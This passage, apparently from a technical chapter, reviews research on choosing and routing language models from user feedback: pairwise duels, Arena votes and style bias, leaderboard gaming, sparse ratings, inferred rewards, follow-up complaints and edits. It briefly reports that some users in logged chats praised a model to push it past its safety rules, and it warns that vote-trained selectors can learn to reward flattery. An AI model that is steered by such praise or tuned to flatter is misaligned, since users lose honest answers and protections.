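Suppose three models have utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Showing answers from the best and the worst gives a regret of 0.2, and showing answers from the top two gives 0.05. The regret is zero only if both answers come from the best model, but then the comparison provides no information about the other models.

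This definition treats a user who sees one excellent and one poor answer as if they got one of intermediate quality. In practice, they can use the excellent answer and ignore the poor one. But they have to read both, and the formula leaves out that effort.

### Routing with duels

The router in Chiang and colleagues' paper uses a version of Thompson sampling from earlier theoretical work. One round goes as follows:

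1. The software turns the prompt into a numerical representation and combines it with the representation of each candidate model.
2. It draws two sets of weights at random, favouring sets that fit users' past choices. An extra "feel-good" term favours weights under which some model looks better than those the other set picked before, which encourages exploration.
3. Each set of weights gives every model an estimated utility. The software picks the top model under each set.
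4. Both models answer, and the user chooses. The software adds the prompt, the pair and the choice to its history.

If utility is a weighted sum of d features, the expected regret after T rounds is at most on the order of d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theory assumes good features, but finding them was difficult. In a first simulation, the researchers described each model with standard OpenAI text representations of questions it was good at. Regret kept growing at nearly the same rate, so the router was learning very little.

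Their solution starts by training a small text model to place questions of the same type close together. They average the representations of five sample questions from each benchmark. A candidate model's representation is a weighted average of these averages, with more weight on the benchmarks where the candidate scores well. The version that worked best counts only benchmarks where the candidate ranks in the top three. Finally, they append the candidate's score and cost on each benchmark.

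The researchers tested the router on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from eleven models on seven benchmarks. They simulated the pairwise choices instead of collecting them from people, using the Bradley-Terry formula with a model's benchmark performance as its utility. Unless they rescaled the scores, a model with 72 percent on a general-knowledge benchmark would beat one with 38 percent in only 58 percent of the simulated comparisons.

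The new representations led to lower regret than OpenAI's, and regret grew more slowly as the rounds went on. But the new representations contained the scores used to generate the choices, so the router had much of the answer from the start. A harder test withheld the ARC benchmark for the first 300 questions, which came from five other benchmarks, then included 120 ARC questions among the next 420. The router still did better than with OpenAI's representations, which is more convincing evidence that it can adapt.

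The second dataset, MixInstruct, has no benchmark scores, only preferences from ChatGPT, which compared the answers of eleven open models. No model ranked first on more than about 21 percent of the examples, so a good router could do much better than any single model. The new method again had lower regret. However, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that language models acting as judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, so ChatGPT's preferences may not match people's.

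Chiang and colleagues define utility as a balance of user satisfaction and a model score, which can reflect performance, cost and latency. Users don't see what the operator paid, so their choice between two answers can't reflect all of that. In the RouterBench test, some of the model representations used the performance score minus 0.05 times the cost, but the simulated choices depended on performance alone. An operator who wants to save money would still have to add a price penalty, as in cost-weighted routing.

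The experiments compare different representations within one algorithm. They include no router that learns from ratings, so they cannot show whether learning from pairwise comparisons works better.

### Matching a user to one model

A clinic or a small company may want one model to use every day instead of a new choice for each prompt. CUPID, which Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, designed for this purpose, looks for that model through a short series of duels. It estimates both how useful each model is and which hidden objectives, such as speed or a low price, matter to the user. In each round, it shows answers from the two models with the highest index, where the index is roughly

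estimated utility + bonus for uncertainty + bonus for matching the user's comments − price penalty.

The comments, such as "I want a cheaper model", are optional. A separate language model compares them with the candidates' specifications. The price penalty rises when the search spends its budget too fast.

In simulations with 25 OpenAI models and at most ten rounds, CUPID always found a suitable model, after 1 to 2.4 rounds on average. In one scenario where only two models met all the requirements, CUPID needed 2.2 rounds, or 4.2 without the comments, while a method modelled on a public leaderboard succeeded in only 60 percent of runs. However, the simulated user compared the models' specifications, not their answers. The requirements included a maximum price and support for particular programming features, and a customer could find models that meet such requirements faster with a search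 form.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a study with 51 people, of whom 41 compared texts and 10 compared images. Participants wrote prompts and used CUPID and the leaderboard-style method side by side, so they judged four answers in each round. They then tried the two models the methods had selected, without knowing which was which.

| Participant's final rating | CUPID's model higher | Tied | CUPID's model lower |
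|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| Staying within budget | 59% | 29% | 12% |

The difference in quality was not statistically significant. The difference in budget ratings was significant, but participants saw how much each method had spent before rating it, and the other method ignored cost by design. The result confirms that CUPID spends less, with no clear loss of quality.

Pairwise comparisons may help most when people can't say what they want. Among the 14 participants who had a list of explicit requirements, 57 percent rated CUPID's model lower in quality and 36 percent rated it higher. Among the 15 who compared texts by their own unstated preferences, 13 percent rated it lower and 67 percent rated it higher. Both groups were small, and neither difference was statistically significant.

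### Sharing what users have in common

Most users won't make a long series of comparisons, so a service could start each new user from what it has learned about earlier ones. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) does this for a tutor with six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. Each student asks 24 questions and compares two answers to each.

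The CODuel algorithm looks for common patterns of preference in completed sessions. For a new student, it starts with a mixture of these patterns and gives more weight to those that fit the student's choices. It sometimes shows a pair that it estimates to be slightly worse if the student's response should help it pick better styles later. A safeguard turns off the use of these patterns unless they have predicted earlier students' choices better than learning about each student separately.

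The tutor must show two different styles, so even a system that knows the student perfectly has some regret. Choosing pairs at random adds more, and the table gives the share of this added regret that each method removed. Each group had 350 simulated students and 8,400 comparisons.

| Method | Eight new profiles | Combined traits | Combined traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning each student separately | 30% | 27% | 28% |
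| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best fixed pair for each student, chosen in hindsight | 76% | 66% | 68% |
| Best rule of CODuel's kind for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Compared with learning separately, sharing lowered regret by 14 to 16 percent in the first quarter of the run and by 27 to 31 percent in the last. In two tests where students had nothing in common, CODuel did about as well as learning separately.

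A language model simulated the students and made all their choices. To check the simulation, two of the researchers judged 204 pairs on behalf of the described students. The model's choices matched theirs 74 and 73 percent of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6 percent of the time. The simulation is therefore about as good as a person guessing what a described student would like, but this check did not compare its choices with those of real students.

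Puech and colleagues also point out that the style students prefer may not be the one that helps them learn. If a student prefers a clear worked example but learns more from a guiding question, CODuel would learn to show the worked example.

### What a comparison costs

Every duel requires two answers. In the earlier routing example, the large model cost 0.6 and the small one 0.1, so comparing them costs 0.7, more than using the large model alone. If the service compares them on 10 percent of prompts and uses the small model for the rest, the average cost falls to 0.16, but the service learns more slowly.

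A pairwise comparison makes the user wait for two answers and read both. Someone in a hurry may pick the first one that looks acceptable. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a chat service that offers comparisons during real conversations and encourages the user to switch to the winning model, so the extra reading can lead to a better answer to the next message. The service's rankings correct for loading time, length and formatting. That makes sense for measuring text quality, but a selector should keep the effect of speed if users value a quick answer.

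Some people also tend to favour the answer on one side. Suppose being on the left adds 0.3 to an answer's apparent utility, and the true gap in utility between the two answers is 0.5. The better answer wins 69 percent of the time on the left and 55 percent on the right. If the software assigns sides at random, the average is again 62 percent, so the bias does almost no harm.

Randomising doesn't help with the timing of the choice. Like a thumbs-up, the choice usually comes before the user has acted on either answer.

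### Length and tone

Changing an answer's position can't cancel the effect of its length and tone, because they are part of the answer. The best evidence comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Arena converts the votes into Bradley-Terry scores, on a scale where a utility gap of 0.5 is about 87 points.

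*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added differences in length and formatting to the formula. Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one 55 percent of the time, a gap of 0.2, and its extra length adds 0.3 to that gap. Correcting for length leaves a gap of −0.1, so the wordy model would win only about 48 percent of the time if the answers were equally long.

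After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the rankings. Length had a much larger effect than headings, lists or bold text.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to the features studied. Length still had more than five times the effect of any other feature, and emojis had almost no effect. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some people had asked the model to make fun of them. A selector trained on such votes could learn to favor cheerful answers as readily as one trained on hearts, with the same risk of flattery.

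These style corrections can also discount real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena later noticed that style had different effects in web search than in ordinary chat, and stopped applying the correction to the search rankings by default. A service would therefore have to estimate the effects of style in its own setting, ideally by randomly showing users longer or shorter versions of the same content.

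Users can also value style. A book chapter published by Manning argues that training is still beneficial if it only makes models more fun. That argument is good for stories or chat but weak when style hides mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then had qualities such as accuracy judged separately, which improved the language models' evaluations but made no significant difference to the crowd workers'.

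### Choosing model versions by votes

Companies also use Arena's votes to choose which version of a model to publish, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before it released Llama 4. Arena didn't require companies to publish every score, so a company could publish only its highest, which is too high on average because of the winner's curse.

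To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise.

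Singh and colleagues simulated the size of the benefit but gave inconsistent results, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the benefit disappears as new votes come in.

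A rough calculation supports the lower figure when the versions are equally good. A score based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores is, on average, about 14 points too high. A lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6 percent of votes, so noise alone would rarely turn a weak model into a leading one.

New votes correct the score but not the choice of version. If the versions differ in style, the company will tend to publish the one that voters like best, which may be better only at winning votes. Arena acknowledged such a case in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it had entered was customised for human preference. Arena added the publicly available version to the rankings separately.

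Training on Arena's data may have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that a language model judges this test, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted. Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

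LMArena says that in September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes had come in after their release. It also started removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Neither change affects a preference for longer answers that most voters share.

Arena now also uses the votes to select answers. Its router, Max, draws on more than five million votes to send each prompt to the model it predicts will do best. Arena entered a version of Max in its own anonymous comparisons, and it ranked first overall with a score of 1,500. Arena trained and evaluated Max on the same kind of vote, so the ranking shows that Max is good at picking answers that Arena's visitors prefer. A stronger test would check those answers for errors, or ask visitors to judge them again after using them.

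## Selectors that learn from few ratings and unlabelled reactions

Arena could train its router on millions of votes because its visitors come to compare models. People who use an assistant for work usually don't rate the answers, so an ordinary service has few ratings but many unlabelled reactions, such as follow-up questions and edited drafts. Researchers have tried to learn more from each rating and to infer from the reactions whether users were satisfied.

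### Choosing which answers to have rated

In their work on limited feedback, Wei and colleagues study a router that answers T prompts but can have only m of the answers rated. A rating can come from a person or from a stronger model acting as a judge, and the router can request it long after giving the answer. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The router picks a model for each prompt as LinUCB does, by estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.
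2. Each time a model has answered another T/m prompts, the router requests one rating for it. With 60,000 prompts and 5,000 ratings, that is one rating for every 12 answers.
3. The router chooses the answer to be rated from all of that model's unrated answers. It picks the one whose prompt leaves its estimate for the model most uncertain.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most on the order of

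d × T × √(K/m),

where K is the number of models and d is the number of features that represent a prompt. The average loss per prompt therefore falls with the square root of m, and halving it takes four times as many ratings. A service that has 1 percent of its answers rated gets a bound ten times as high as one that has them all rated. If it stops collecting ratings, the bound on the average loss stops falling. Wei and colleagues' lower bounds shrink with m at the same rate, so a better algorithm couldn't avoid this cost.

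The paper's simulation used 60,000 prompts from Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4, with six models to choose from. The table compares the regret of the paper's algorithm with that of a router that requests ratings for the answer it has just given.

| Ratings | Regret, rating the current answer | Regret, choosing among past answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,790 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 3,021 | 2,296 |
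| 10,000 | 2,538 | 1,839 |
| 20,000 | 2,091 | 1,568 |

The router did better with 5,000 well-chosen ratings than with 10,000 ratings of current answers. Having all six models answer the same prompt, and rating every answer, helped even more. With 1,000 such requests, or 6,000 ratings, regret fell to 673, which was lower than with 20,000 ratings of single answers. Choosing among past prompts made little difference in this setting.

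No users took part. Wei and colleagues derived the rewards from GPT-4's rankings and fitted them with a linear formula, the same form their algorithm assumes. The freedom to go back to old answers suits a paid annotator better than a user, who may no longer remember the question.

### Filling gaps with predicted rewards

A router can also predict the rewards it doesn't observe. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on benchmark results to do this. After the chosen model answers and receives its score, the network predicts how some of the other models would have scored on the same question. Unlike a surrogate index, which predicts a future outcome, the network predicts scores for answers that no model wrote.

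The two proposed algorithms are CABS-C and CABS-D. CABS-C subtracts from the predicted rewards an estimate of how much the network usually overrates or underrates each model, then trains a single reward estimator on observed and predicted rewards together. CABS-D runs CABS-C alongside a second learner that uses only observed rewards. It draws each choice from a mixture of the two learners' recommendations, giving more weight to the learner that seems to be performing better.

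If the network predicts rewards for s other models in each round, the regret of CABS-C is at most on the order of

√(d × T × K/(s + 1)) + ε × √(T × K²/(s + 1)),

again ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the largest random error in a prediction. With accurate predictions for four of ten other models, the router learns as if it had 11/5 = 2.2 models to choose from instead of 11. The second term is the price of pooling, because errors in the predictions go straight into the reward estimates. The bound for CABS-D is the smaller of this one and the bound for a learner that ignores predictions.

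Sridhar and colleagues tested what happens when the predictions are poor. On RouterBench, they lowered the predicted rewards of the better half of the models, raised those of the worse half and added random noise. These are the average regrets when cost had little weight in the reward, with LinUCB as a learner that uses no predictions:

| | Original predictions | Shift 0.1, noise 0.1 | Shift 0.2, noise 0.5 |
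|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| CABS-C | 0.254 | 0.264 | 0.276 |
| CABS-D | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.246 |

Pooling gave a small advantage that disappeared once the predictions got worse. When cost mattered more, CABS-C did worse than LinUCB even with the original predictions. The theory assumes that each model's prediction error is a constant plus random noise, but the measured errors also depended on the question, which subtracting a constant can't correct.

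CABS-D stayed ahead of LinUCB even with the worst predictions. The theorem guarantees only that CABS-D will do about as well as the better of its two learners, so it doesn't explain this lead. Either the corrupted predictions still contained useful information or part of the lead has another cause. CABS-D also evaluates CABS-C partly with the predicted rewards, so a network that overestimates the rewards of the models CABS-C prefers could cause CABS-D to give CABS-C too much weight. This test may not have exposed that weakness.

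Using more predictions didn't help CABS-D either. When cost had a low weight, it earned an average reward of 0.675 using only predictions far from the observed score, and 0.643 using all of them.

All the rewards in these tests combine benchmark scores with prices, and the router observes one true reward in every round. The method therefore fills in the results of models that didn't run, but it doesn't solve the problem of users who don't respond.

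### Correcting predictions with random ratings

A service could train a model to predict whether each user was satisfied, and use its few real ratings to measure how wrong the predictions are. Suppose predicted satisfaction averages 0.80 over 10,000 answers. The service picks 400 of these answers at random and gets a rating for every one. On these 400, the prediction averages 0.81 and the users' ratings average 0.66, so the predictions are 0.15 too high. The corrected estimate is

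0.80 + (0.66 − 0.81) = 0.65.

This works because the 400 answers were chosen at random, so the predictor's average error on them is a fair estimate of its average error on all 10,000. The predictor doesn't have to be accurate. If it had predicted 0.80 for every answer, the calculation would give 0.80 + (0.66 − 0.80) = 0.66, which is the average of the 400 ratings.

Better predictions make the estimate more precise. If ratings are 0 or 1, the average of 400 ratings has a standard error of about 0.024. If the gap between rating and prediction has a standard deviation of 0.2, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.01. Matching that precision with ratings alone would take more than 2,200 ratings. Predictions that are barely related to the ratings don't give this gain, and very erratic ones make the estimate less precise than using the ratings alone.

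The correction is unreliable when users choose whether to rate. Suppose 6,500 of the 10,000 users were satisfied and 3,500 were not. This time the service waits for people to rate, and 325 satisfied and 75 dissatisfied users do so, perhaps because many dissatisfied users closed the app in annoyance. The 400 ratings now average 0.81. If the prediction also averages 0.81 on these answers, it appears accurate and the correction is zero. The estimate then stays at 0.80, although true satisfaction is 0.65.

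When the service invites a random sample of users, it needs an answer from nearly all of them. If only a tenth reply, those who do are volunteers too. A high response rate is easier to get with one short question than with a survey. The service also can't simply average the ratings collected by Wei and colleagues' algorithm, because that algorithm is designed to pick unusual prompts.

A selector has to estimate the error in predicted satisfaction separately for each model, and perhaps for each kind of request. Correcting only the overall average, for example by subtracting 0.15 from every model's prediction, would not change the models' order or the selector's choices. With eight models, 400 ratings split evenly give 50 per model. If the gap between rating and prediction has a standard deviation of 0.4, each model's estimate has a standard error of almost 0.06, which is too large to distinguish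 two models whose satisfaction differs by 0.05.

### Minimising cost under a satisfaction target

The designer of a cost-weighted router has to pick a weight on cost. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, let the designer set a target instead, such as satisfying the user with 80 percent of answers. The router looks for the cheapest way to meet it. For each request, it picks the model with the lowest value of

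cost − λ × (optimistic estimate of the chance of satisfaction).

Here λ is the weight on satisfaction, which the router adjusts after every answer. With a target of 80 percent and a step size of η, a dissatisfied user raises λ by 0.8η and a satisfied one lowers it by 0.2η, to a minimum of zero. λ therefore stays steady on average when four in five answers satisfy the user. Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1 and satisfies the user 70 percent of the time, while an expensive one costs 0.6 and satisfies them 95 percent of the time. The router switches to the expensive model when λ rises above 0.5/0.25 = 2, the extra cost divided by the gain in satisfaction, and switches back after a run of satisfied responses brings λ below 2.

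An average of exactly 80 percent would miss the target about half the time through bad luck, so the router aims higher by a safety margin. Anjarlekar and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability such as 95 percent, the share of satisfying answers over the whole run of T requests will be at least the target. They also prove that the expected extra cost grows roughly with the square root of T. They measure it against the cheapest fixed rule, possibly a randomised one, that meets the same requirement with full knowledge of the user's preferences. The proof assumes that:

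- the chance of satisfaction follows a logistic formula, with known features for each prompt and model and fixed but unknown weights
- prompts arrive independently from a distribution that doesn't change
- the user reports after every answer whether it was satisfactory
- one fallback model has a known chance of satisfying the user, which is the same for every prompt and above the target
- the router knows every model's cost and the total number of requests in advance, and that number is large enough

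The guarantee applies only to the overall success rate, not to each type of request. A router could meet an 80 percent target while failing on every medical question, if those make up less than a fifth of the requests. The guarantee also measures success by the user's report, so an answer that gets a good report through flattery counts as a success.

The paper doesn't give a number for "large enough", but its prescribed safety margin suggests one. At 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 14.8/√T, where T is the number of requests. With 1,000 requests, this raises the target satisfaction rate by 47 percentage points to 127 percent, which is impossible. With 10,000 requests, the target would be about 95 percent, but one person sending 20 requests a day would take well over a year to send that many. By the paper's approximation, a router given the user's preferences in advance would need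 a margin of only about 2 points for 1,000 requests, so the margin in the proof is probably far larger than necessary.

In simulations with a target of 80 percent, the router met the requirement in almost every trial. It almost never did without the safety margin or without the updates to λ. Anjarlekar and colleagues also ran it with five real models on 100 requests. A judge model scored the answers on six qualities, and a fixed formula turned the scores into simulated satisfaction. As they relaxed the target, the router used the cheapest model more often. None of these tests used satisfaction reports from real users.

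Selection methods commonly assume feedback after every answer. In *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution*, Poon, Dai and colleagues (2025) study a system that tries another model whenever the user is dissatisfied and shows that model the earlier attempts. They assume that the user gives a clear yes or no at every step. Most real users instead type another message, and the system has to infer from it what they thought of the previous answer.

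### Inferring a reward from reactions

Designers usually assign each type of reaction a fixed value. Facebook once counted an emoji reaction as worth five likes, and critics said this weighting promoted toxic, low-quality news. Fixed values also assume that a reaction means the same thing from everyone.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) describes a way to learn from unlabelled reactions. The setting is a contextual bandit, except that the learner observes a reaction instead of a reward. The learner must still maximise a hidden reward of 0 or 1, which is possible only if reactions are related to that reward in some regular way. The paper assumes that the reaction depends only on the reward, so every satisfied user behaves alike whatever they were shown. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the reaction depend on the chosen option as well, but not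 on the user.

Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, allow users to differ. One person may click on things they like and another on things that annoy them. They make three assumptions:

- each user expresses satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction in the same way for all content
- a user's reaction fully reveals which of the three it is, to anyone who knows that user's habits
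- if the system chose at random, users would be indifferent more than half the time

The learner then tries to guess from the reaction which option the user had seen. Say an app shows four kinds of item equally often, so each has a 25 percent chance beforehand. When a certain user scrolls past, all four remain about equally likely, and the reaction tells the learner nothing. When the same user laughs, the item was a cartoon 70 percent of the time. If laughing were a sign of indifference, this couldn't happen. For an indifferent reaction,

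P(option | reaction) = P(indifferent | option) × P(option) / P(indifferent) ≤ 2 × P(option),

because P(indifferent | option) is at most 1 and P(indifferent) is above one half. The limit here is 50 percent, so the learner concludes that this user cares about cartoons one way or the other. With only two equally likely options the limit is 100 percent, so this test could never detect a strong reaction in a comparison of two models.

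The test doesn't show whether the user was pleased or annoyed. To tell the two apart, the method needs a signal that dissatisfied users sometimes give and satisfied users never do, such as pressing a dislike button. A strong reaction without this signal counts as 1. One with it counts as a large negative number, to make up for dissatisfied users who don't press the button. If one in four dissatisfied users presses it, a press counts as −4 and the other three reactions count as 1 each. The average is −0.25, so an option that annoys people still gets a negative score. The designer has to guess the share of dissatisfied users who press the button, so part of the reward is still set by hand.

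Maghakian and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation of 100 users and 100 words, in which half the users gave the words the opposite meaning. The method correctly separated the two groups of users and the two groups of words. In a simulation based on the Facebook pages of five news outlets, a learner rewarded for comments increased dissatisfaction among the readers of three outlets, while the new method served all five groups about equally well. The simulated readers reacted according to their type and their hidden satisfaction, as the method assumes, so the simulation doesn't show how often real readers react this way.

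The best evidence comes from an image recommendation product with hundreds of millions of users. Maghakian and colleagues compared two versions against the product's existing reward, which engineers had tuned by hand. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Change from the hand-tuned reward | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied | +7% (0 to +15%) | +3% (−2 to +5%) | +7% (−25 to +27%) |
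| Satisfied or not | +1% (−7 to +9%) | −5% (−9 to −1%) | +34% (+14 to +56%) |

With only two hidden states, the method treated dislikes as a sign of interest and produced a third more of them. The three-state version roughly matched the hand-tuned reward. The paper's discussion says this version did better, but none of the three differences between the two is clear. Matching the hand-tuned reward is still useful, since nobody had to spend months adjusting weights.

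For chat, the weak point is the assumption that a user reacts in the same way to all content. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. The same person may laugh at a good joke and at an absurd mistake. An interaction-grounded learner could have made the same error as Meta's reward model, which treated hearts sent at the end of a conversation as praise for the goodbye.

### What follow-up messages reveal

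Written messages are less ambiguous than heart reactions. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in the messages people sent after an answer. They used two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS comes from the website now called Arena.

Every follow-up message in 109 conversations was labelled for feedback. Praise was rare, and most feedback was negative: users rephrased the request, pointed out an error with or without a correction, or asked for something the answer had left out. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The definition of negative feedback is broad, since it includes a request for more detail even if the user liked the answer.

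Praise was a risky reward. In both collections, the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Many of the praised answers in LMSYS came from conversations in which users tried to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage it to go further. Praise in WildChat looked better in one respect, because it tended to follow clear and demanding requests. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of answers in every group, so they explain little of the negative feedback.

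Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o mini to find feedback in a much larger set of conversations. On the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36 percent of the messages with feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none. Some of the noise in the results below therefore comes from GPT-4o mini's errors rather than from users.

### When training on them helped

The simplest approach is to train a model towards answers that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints. Liu and colleagues compared this with ways of using what the complaint said. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers, either from the original request alone or with the user's complaint in view, and trained two older models with seven billion parameters on the results. GPT-4 judged the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex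 requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise as good, complaints as bad | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
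| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which required no feedback. Using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions but much worse results on the complex requests, where Vicuna scored lower than it had at the start. With LMSYS data, the complaints helped one of the two models on MT-Bench and again hurt both on WildBench.

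One possible reason is that training on the complaints leads a model to guess what users want but haven't said. If a user asks for a plot and then for a label on the y-axis, the rewritten answer includes the label from the start. This helps when a request is short and leaves things out. WildBench requests usually state in detail what the user wants, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models follow detailed instructions less closely.

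The problem may also lie in the reward model, which penalised answers for addressing a complaint it hadn't been shown. On LMSYS, the model compared new answers written with and without access to the user's complaint. It preferred those written with access only 19 percent of the time, but this rose to 48 percent when it was also given the complaint.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested this explanation directly in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). They had a model plant one error in each of 500 good answers, in four different ways. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command, so the command would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. A large and a small model then revised the faulty answers, with or without simulated feedback. The researchers did the same with 1,000 real conversations.

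| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, small model | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. This judge preferred the corrected answer in 55 percent of the planted-error cases where the large model had succeeded only with feedback, and in 34 percent of the real conversations. A model that can't find an error by itself also tends to miss it when judging, and the user's message is most valuable in those cases.

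The evidence from planted errors is stronger than that from real conversations. With planted errors, the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed well with human labels (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). In the real conversations, agreement was poor (0.24), and the check tested whether the revision had addressed the user's message, which favours the version written with access to that message. The experiment shows that Liu and colleagues' judge could have undervalued the feedback. Because it covers only the revision of a single answer, it does not show that training on complaints would make a model better at new requests.

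Before using the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that reflected personal taste. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Training a model on that complaint would teach it to suggest vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Only 48 percent of the complaints contained something that should apply to anyone who made the same request. A selector that keeps a record of each user could still use the remaining complaints as context for that user's later requests.

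### Learning from edits

A user can also correct a draft without describing what was wrong with it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes PRELUDE, a framework in which a writing assistant tries to learn the preferences behind a user's edits. The assistant is scored by how much the user edits its drafts, and less editing is better. The paper's algorithm, CIPHER, has a language model describe the preference that an edit suggests. For a new request, it looks up the descriptions from similar earlier requests and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

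Suppose an assistant drafts "I am writing to inform you that our meeting has been moved to Thursday", and the user shortens it to "Our meeting's now on Thursday". CIPHER might record that this user likes short, informal emails, and the next draft to a colleague would then need less editing. But a preference learned from an email to a friend would make an email to a judge too informal, so CIPHER uses preferences from similar past requests instead of applying every preference to every draft.

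CIPHER did better than the other methods on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 played the user and made all the edits. The paper leaves tests with people for later. A simulated user has a consistent preference and edits every draft that departs from it, while a real user who is short of time may send a mediocre draft unchanged.

An edit contains more information than most follow-up messages. It provides two versions of a text for the same request and shows which one the user would rather send, much like a pairwise comparison. It also shows the exact wording they wanted, which a message like "make it friendlier" doesn't. But an edit lacks the reason that a follow-up message usually gives. If the user changes Thursday to Friday, the draft may have contained a mistake, or the meeting may have moved again. Changing one digit in an invoice can matter more than rewriting three paragraphs for tone, but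 it barely affects a score based on the amount of editing.

Unedited text is an ambiguous signal, just as code can stay in a project because nobody checked it. The user may have been happy with the draft, or may have copied it into another program and rewritten it there, where the assistant can't see the changes. A system that treats every untouched draft as a success would learn from both cases as if the user had been happy with the draft.
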